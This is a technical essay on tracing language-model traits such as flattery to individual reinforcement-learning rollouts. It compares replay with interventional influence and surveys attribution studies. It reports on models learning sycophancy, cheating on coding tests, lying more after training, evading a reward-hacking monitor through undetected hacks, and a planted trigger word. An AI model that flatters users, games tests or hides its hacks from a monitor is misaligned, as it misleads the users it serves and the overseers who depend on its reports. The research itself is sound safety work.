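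This is a worst case, but we can calculate a typical one exactly. Suppose both machines always pay, and measure the final policy by its log-odds. In each round, the log-odds rise by η/p with probability p and fall by η/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The average change is zero whatever p is, so an early shift in the log-odds persists in full, on average. If the log is held fixed instead, each win on the left machine multiplies the shift by 1 − η(1 − p)/p, and each win on the right machine multiplies it by 1 − ηp/(1 − p). The average of these factors, weighted by p and 1 − p, is 1 − η per round.

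Interventional influence therefore never fades in this example, while expected replay is multiplied by 1 − η each round. With η = 0.001, replay recovers 90% of the influence after 100 rounds, 37% after 1,000 and almost none after 10,000. The fraction recovered depends on the product of the learning rate and the number of rounds, which also limits how much the learner can learn. If one machine pays more often than the other, the log-odds move by at most η per round on average, so it takes at least 1/η rounds to move them by 1. By then, replay may fail to recover a large part of an early rollout's influence.

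The size of the gap between replay and intervention also depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, if two choices always received the same reward, there would be no further updates, so replay and intervention would give the same result. When rewards differ, some of the gap can remain.

Liu and colleagues give a more favourable bound for long runs of PPO, under the assumption that the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds since the rollout. After N rounds, the sampling effect is then at most

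eᵅNᵅ − 1

times a bound on the optimisation effect, where α grows with the initial learning rate, the largest gradient and the size of the scores. For α = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, this is about 8%. If the sampling effect instead added up to 1% in every round, as it might with a constant learning rate, their general bound would allow it to reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000 times the bound on the optimisation effect.

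The 8% is relative to the largest effect the later updates could have on a shift in any direction. If a rollout's replay influence is much smaller than that maximum, the sampling effect could still exceed that influence or reverse its sign. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect dominates.

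## When can a language model's trait be traced to particular rollouts?

If a trained model flatters its users, a developer can trace the flattery to a particular rollout only if that rollout's effect on the model lasted through the rest of training. Some training methods erase such effects, and others amplify them. A simple model with three possible answers can illustrate both cases, though real networks differ from it in important ways.

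### A flattering answer and a plain one

Suppose a user asks a language model to check some algebra. One possible answer is correct and praises the user, another is correct and plain, and the third is wrong. The grader gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. At the start, the model gives the three answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. We can measure the trait by the log-odds of flattery,

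ψ = ln(π(flattering)/π(plain)),

which is 0 at the start and positive when flattering answers are more common than plain ones.

Suppose the first batch contains, by chance, more flattering answers than plain ones, and the update moves their probabilities to 0.33 and 0.27. This raises ψ to 0.20 and increases the share of correct answers that flatter the user from 50% to 55%. The update rule determines how this shift changes as training continues.

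*Mirror descent* improves the objective while keeping the new policy close to the current one in KL divergence. With a KL penalty of weight κ, each update multiplies the probability of answer y by

exp(η[R(y) − κ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))])

and rescales. Taking the ratio of the two correct answers gives

ψ_new = ψ + η(R_flattering − R_plain) − ηκ(ψ − ψ_ref),

where ψ_ref is the reference model's log-odds. Both answers earn the same reward, so only the last term matters, and each update multiplies the distance from ψ_ref by 1 − ηκ. With η = 1 and κ = 0.01, the nudge halves about every 69 updates, and after 1,000 updates only 0.004% of it is left. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same kind of decay for the log-odds between right and wrong answers, in the limit of small steps.

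Without the penalty, κ = 0 and nothing pulls ψ back. Later updates remove the wrong answer but preserve the ratio between the correct ones, so ψ stays at 0.20.

The softmax policy gradient, as we saw earlier, enlarges the lead of the more common of two correct answers. Each correct answer's reward exceeds the average by q, the probability of the wrong answer, so one step gives

ψ_new = ψ + ηq(π(flattering) − π(plain)).

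The lead stops growing only when the model no longer gives wrong answers. When the lead is small, each step multiplies ψ by 1 + ηq(1 − q)/2 and adds 3ηq(1 − q)/2 to the log-odds of a correct answer. For small steps, then, ψ grows as the cube root of the odds of a correct answer. Those odds rise 66-fold, from 1.5 to 99, by the time the probability of a wrong answer falls to 1%, so a very small nudge would grow about fourfold. The nudge in this example grows slightly less, from 0.20 to 0.77.

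| Update rule | ψ after the nudge | ψ at the end | Flattering share of correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, κ = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| Mirror descent, κ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Softmax gradient, until wrong answers reach 1% | 0.20 | 0.77 | 68% |

### When the grader and the reference model decide

Suppose the grader slightly prefers flattery and gives flattering answers a bonus of 0.05. Under mirror descent with a penalty, ψ then stops changing when

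ψ = ψ_ref + 0.05/κ.

With κ = 0.01, the bonus adds 5 to the log-odds. If the reference model gives both correct answers equally often, the trained model flatters the user in 99.3% of its correct answers. This matches the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also derives.

The formula has no term for any particular rollout. The model receives the bonus through flattering rollouts, but a different random sample of them would have given it the same bonus. Suppose each update also adds a random nudge of about 0.01 in either direction. The penalty keeps the sum of these nudges from ever growing much beyond about 0.07, compared with the shift of 5 from the grader. The developer should therefore look for the cause of the trait in the grader and the reference model.

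*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few answers, since the optimum gives every answer some probability. This is true, but the probability may be too small to matter in practice. With a bonus of 0.05 and DeepSeek's κ of 0.001, the plain answer's probability is about 2 in 10²².

Real graders sometimes reward flattery. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a medical-conversation environment that partially rewards a model for sycophancy, to study how to prevent it from learning the trait. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) ran a cruder test, training models with a fake reward tied to the word "absolutely". Both a model that reasons before answering and one that doesn't ended up using the word in nearly every rollout because the grader rewarded it, though the reasoning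 model learned to exploit the reward sooner.

How much a change in reward affects a model's behavior can depend on the starting model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models, one with assigned rules for its character and the other with rules grounded in values. It then tested them on coding problems whose tests conflict with the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The first model cheated on 52% of problems after training that rewarded cheating and 0.5% after ordinary coding training. For the second model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%.

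### When the starting model or early chance decides

Without the penalty, mirror descent preserves every update, so the final ψ is the starting value plus the sum of the updates. If each of 1,000 updates moves ψ by 0.01 in a random direction, their sum is typically about 0.3 in either direction. A starting model that flatters nine times as often as it answers plainly has a ψ of 2.2, so most of the final trait comes from the starting model. The rest comes from many small updates, which a developer could in principle trace to individual rollouts, but no single rollout would explain much.

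This changes if the grader has any preference. When η = 1, a bonus of 0.05 adds 0.05 to ψ in every update, so without a penalty ψ grows without limit.

Chance can matter much more under the softmax gradient. With the same grader and starting model, the final model would have flattered the user in 32% of its correct answers rather than 68% if the first batch had favoured plain answers instead. A small nudge grows fourfold if it comes at the start, but only 2.2-fold if it comes when wrong answers are already down to 10%. On a harder question, where wrong answers start at 90%, an early nudge grows almost tenfold.

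Replaying the log would miss this growth, because replay holds the later rollouts fixed, and the nudge then stays close to its original size if the steps are small. The nudge grows only because a model with a higher ψ samples flattering answers more often and then learns from them. In this example, interventional influence is therefore about four times replay influence, however small the learning rate.

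Adding a KL penalty to the softmax gradient doesn't immediately stop the growth. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. In the three-answer model, a small lead keeps growing until the probability of a wrong answer falls to roughly κ. Once wrong answers are almost gone, the penalty halves the lead about every 140 steps, with η = 1 and κ = 0.01. If flattery has already reached 99% of correct answers, the penalty's pull is about 25 times weaker. A run of ordinary length could therefore end with a trait that arose by chance.

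### What shared parameters add

The three-answer model gives each answer its own parameter. In a neural network, all answers to all prompts share parameters, so training on a flattering answer to an algebra question may also make the model more flattering when it answers medical questions. Training on a plain answer could have the same effect if it strengthens parameters that flattering answers also use, so the rollouts that cause a trait don't necessarily display it.

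*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that two models lied more often on MASK, a test of honesty, after ordinary coding training that didn't reward lying. Their rates of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% and from 18.2% to 22.7%. Searching the coding rollouts for lies might not reveal the cause, because the change could have come from code that contained no lies.

Shared parameters also mean that nudges may fade in some directions and not in others. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's settings whether nudges to a given trait will fade, and has to measure it.

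### Attribution within one round

The most common way to measure a training example's effect is to compare gradients. *TracIn*, a method for fixed datasets, multiplies the gradient of an example's loss by the gradient of some target behaviour to estimate how far a training step on the example moves the target. *A Snapshot of Influence* applies this method to PPO one round at a time. It scores each record in the latest batch by its effect on either the log-probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the average reward.

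In small games, the most harmful records usually had inaccurate advantages. For example, an agent on a grid might get a positive advantage for moving away from its goal. In a driving simulator, an agent learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those that paired slowing down with a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, they came mainly from similar traffic situations. Once the behaviour was nearly established, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

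That last phase is a problem for anyone who notices a trait only after training, because by then the latest batch may contain hardly any information about where the trait came from. The method also leaves out all feedback from later rounds, and the paper acknowledges that its scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

The scores were still useful for speeding up training. In each round, the researchers removed records with negative scores and trained on the rest. In the games and simulators, this cut the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20% to 67%. They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using 256 rollouts per round for 109 rounds. Removing about half the rollouts let the model surpass standard training in fewer than half as many rounds and cut total runtime by a factor of about four. The improvement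 also held on text from a different dataset, as measured by a second toxicity classifier not used in training.

Each filtered model generated its own later rollouts, so the comparison of whole runs includes feedback. But it tests the filter as a whole and can't show whether any one score was right. The grader also rewarded the same thing in both runs, so the experiment shows how to reach a trait faster but doesn't identify which rollouts the trait depended on.

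### Attribution across rounds

Scores for a single round can have the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues followed records from a simulated moon landing over several rounds and found that some that looked harmful at first helped in the long run. Their workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, extended attribution across rounds but held the later batches fixed, so it measured a form of replay influence. Their later method, RL-IF, can also include the sampling effect.

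To check the scores, they picked 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each for two simulated walking robots. After removing a subset, they retrained the policy 32 times with fresh later rollouts and averaged the change in loss. They then compared these average changes with the sums of the estimated influences.

| Method | Rank correlation, Ant robot | Rank correlation, HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
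| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following a record's effect through later updates clearly helped, while including the sampling effect made almost no difference. However, the test covered only two rounds, so the altered policy had just one chance to change its data. A correlation of about 0.2 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

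The result was different in FrozenLake, a small grid game, where Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single records. The full method had a correlation of 0.69 with these estimates, compared with 0.46 without the sampling effect and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the evidence for the full method's advantage is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues note that FrozenLake had a higher learning rate and a much less sharply curved loss than the robot tasks. They did not report the same measurements for a language model, so we don't know whether language models are closer to FrozenLake or to the robot tasks.

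They also tested filtering on a language model, training GPT-Neo on the toxicity task for 300 rounds with 64 rollouts per round. The method recorded two rounds at a time, removed up to 10% of the records, and retrained on the rest before generating new text. It left out the sampling effect, so it ignored feedback within each pair of rounds. Even so, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as filtering one round at a time.

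Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, define an example's influence as how much removing it changes the final training reward. Their practical score measures how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all the examples. Selecting data by this score improved rewards and sped up convergence. But the score follows the original run's optimisation path and doesn't regenerate the rollouts a changed model would have produced. Rege also notes that the score applies to items in the dataset, which a model may answer many times, rather than to a single recorded rollout.

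A score based on reward can also fail to distinguish rollouts that affect a trait differently. In the three-answer model, a flattering rollout and a plain one get the same score because they have the same effect on the average reward at the start, although they push ψ in opposite directions. To trace flattery, a developer needs a target that measures it, which could be the log-probability target from *A Snapshot of Influence* applied to flattering answers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) comes closer to tracing a trait that the reward doesn't measure. It uses attribution during PPO training to filter out rollouts that may have reached the right answer through spurious reasoning.

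### Tracing a planted behaviour

To plant a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, Nautiyal first used ten training examples to teach it to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal then trained the model for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a reward bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received this bonus.

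The attribution methods found the right steps far more often than chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size worked about as well. GRPO can only learn when rewards within a group differ, and the bonus makes them differ. A large gradient therefore often indicated that a rollout had received the bonus, but gradient size does not measure anything specific to "QZXBT". Within the steps that had trained the model, no method found the right rollouts more often than chance, and none could have, because the first analysis recorded only one combined gradient per step.

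Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs contained only hashes of the original text, so Nautiyal used responses from a saved copy of the model. Between 82% and 93% of that copy's responses contained "QZXBT", and the model gave the rest unusually low probability. A response's average log-probability therefore predicted whether it contained the word at least as well as any gradient method did.

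After correcting for this, Nautiyal measured how often the gradient's direction ranked a response with the word above one without it. The results for three training runs were 49%, 62% and 63%, where chance is 50%. A fresh set of responses from the second model gave 53%, which is not clearly better than chance. A developer who had analysed only one run, or one set of responses, could have concluded either that the direction distinguishes responses with the word or that it doesn't.

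The only consistent signal came from the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves, which had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from real occurrences of the word. In the gradient of a whole response, the other tokens obscured this signal. Scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts may therefore work better, though flattery is harder to locate than a nonsense word because it can be spread across a response.

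### What removing the boosted rollouts showed

Nautiyal also provides the most direct evidence that a set of rollouts caused a behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal removed all the boosted rollouts and retrained. The share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect in any run.

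Without the boosted rollouts, the model in the first run still produced the word on about 65% of prompts. By this measure, the ten warm-up examples account for most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning accounts for the remaining 35 points. This fits the three-answer model, in which both the starting model and the grader can contribute to a trait.

But the experiment doesn't show that any single boosted rollout mattered. Removing every rollout that received a bonus has about the same effect as removing the bonus from the grader. If Nautiyal had removed only some of them, the others might have taught the model the same behaviour. Nautiyal also doesn't say whether the retrained model generated its later rollouts afresh, so we can't tell whether the drop measures replay or intervention.

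Chance also had a large effect. In the main experiment, three runs with the same settings but different random seeds produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. These differences are as large as the effect of removing all the boosted rollouts in the earlier setup.

### A trait as a probability over runs

When identical settings produce such different models, a developer may learn more by asking how likely training is to produce a trait. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a measurement of the trained model as a random variable and define an example's influence as the difference between the measurement's distributions with and without that example. This difference may be a change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

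These measures can rank examples differently. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A method that estimates only average effects would rank the second point too low.

The same can happen with flattery. Suppose some warm-up examples raise the share of correct answers from 10% to 60% before reinforcement learning starts, without favouring either flattering or plain answers. Without these examples, training under the softmax gradient would enlarge a small early lead 9.6-fold instead of fourfold. More runs would end with a strong preference for either flattering or plain answers, but the average log-odds would still be zero. The warm-up examples therefore make the trait more consistent across runs without changing its average.

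A single rollout's effect on such a distribution may be real but very hard to measure. Suppose chance in the early updates spreads ψ across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one flattering rollout adds 0.02 to ψ. The softmax gradient then enlarges whichever lead exists, so the rollout raises the probability that flattery wins from 50% to 51.6%. To detect that difference at twice its standard error, a developer would need almost 8,000 runs with the rollout and as many without it.

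A model that flatters users would usually have done so even without the particular rollouts in question. But a developer who wants to prevent flattery in future runs needs to know how much the training data or grader affects its probability, and this effect is easier to measure for a large group of rollouts or a change to the grader.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues developed their method for fixed datasets, where the randomness comes from the initial parameters and the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, each run must also sample its own rollouts. Replaying one log of rollouts with different initial parameters would leave out the randomness in sampling, which the softmax gradient amplifies.

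### Filtering out a trait during training

Developers can also remove unwanted rollouts during training. The model then generates its next rollouts after learning from the filtered batch, so this kind of experiment includes feedback. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this in environments where a monitor could detect only some forms of reward hacking. When the researchers removed every detected hack from training, the models still learned to hack, but almost always in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Penalising detected hacks had a similar result.

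The three-answer model suggests why. Suppose an answer can flatter the user in its opening or its closing sentence, and the grader adds a bonus of 0.05 in either case. If a filter removes only answers that open with flattery, those that close with it still get the bonus, and with κ = 0.01 their log-odds relative to the plain answer still rise by 5. Without the filter, the model does learn to flatter from the removed rollouts, but it can learn the same trait from the others.

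Tracing broad traits is difficult even without feedback. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used several attribution methods to find the examples responsible for traits that language models had learned from a fixed set of responses, then removed those examples and retrained. For most of the broad traits they tested, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean or presenting both sides of an issue, filtering had little effect. Nautiyal cites a similar finding about sycophancy, which was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out would have meant removing much of the data.

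Filtering has worked for a narrower behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 7-billion-parameter model had learned from preference data to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to find the responsible examples. Removing these examples and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour. Filtering may work better here because fewer examples teach a model to comply with particular requests than teach it a general style, so a filter can catch a larger share of them.

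None of these experiments fully tests whether a developer can trace a language model's broad trait to particular rollouts. Liu and colleagues removed selected records and retrained with fresh rollouts, but they measured the performance of simulated robots and game agents. Nautiyal removed rollouts from a language model's training, but studied a planted word rather than a broad trait and did not specify how the later rollouts were generated. The filtering experiments in reinforcement learning let the filtering affect the model's later rollouts, but they removed whatever a monitor or a score flagged throughout the run. A direct test would remove the rollouts that an attribution method links to a trait such as flattery, let the model generate all later rollouts afresh, and compare the results over many runs with those from removing the same number of rollouts at random.
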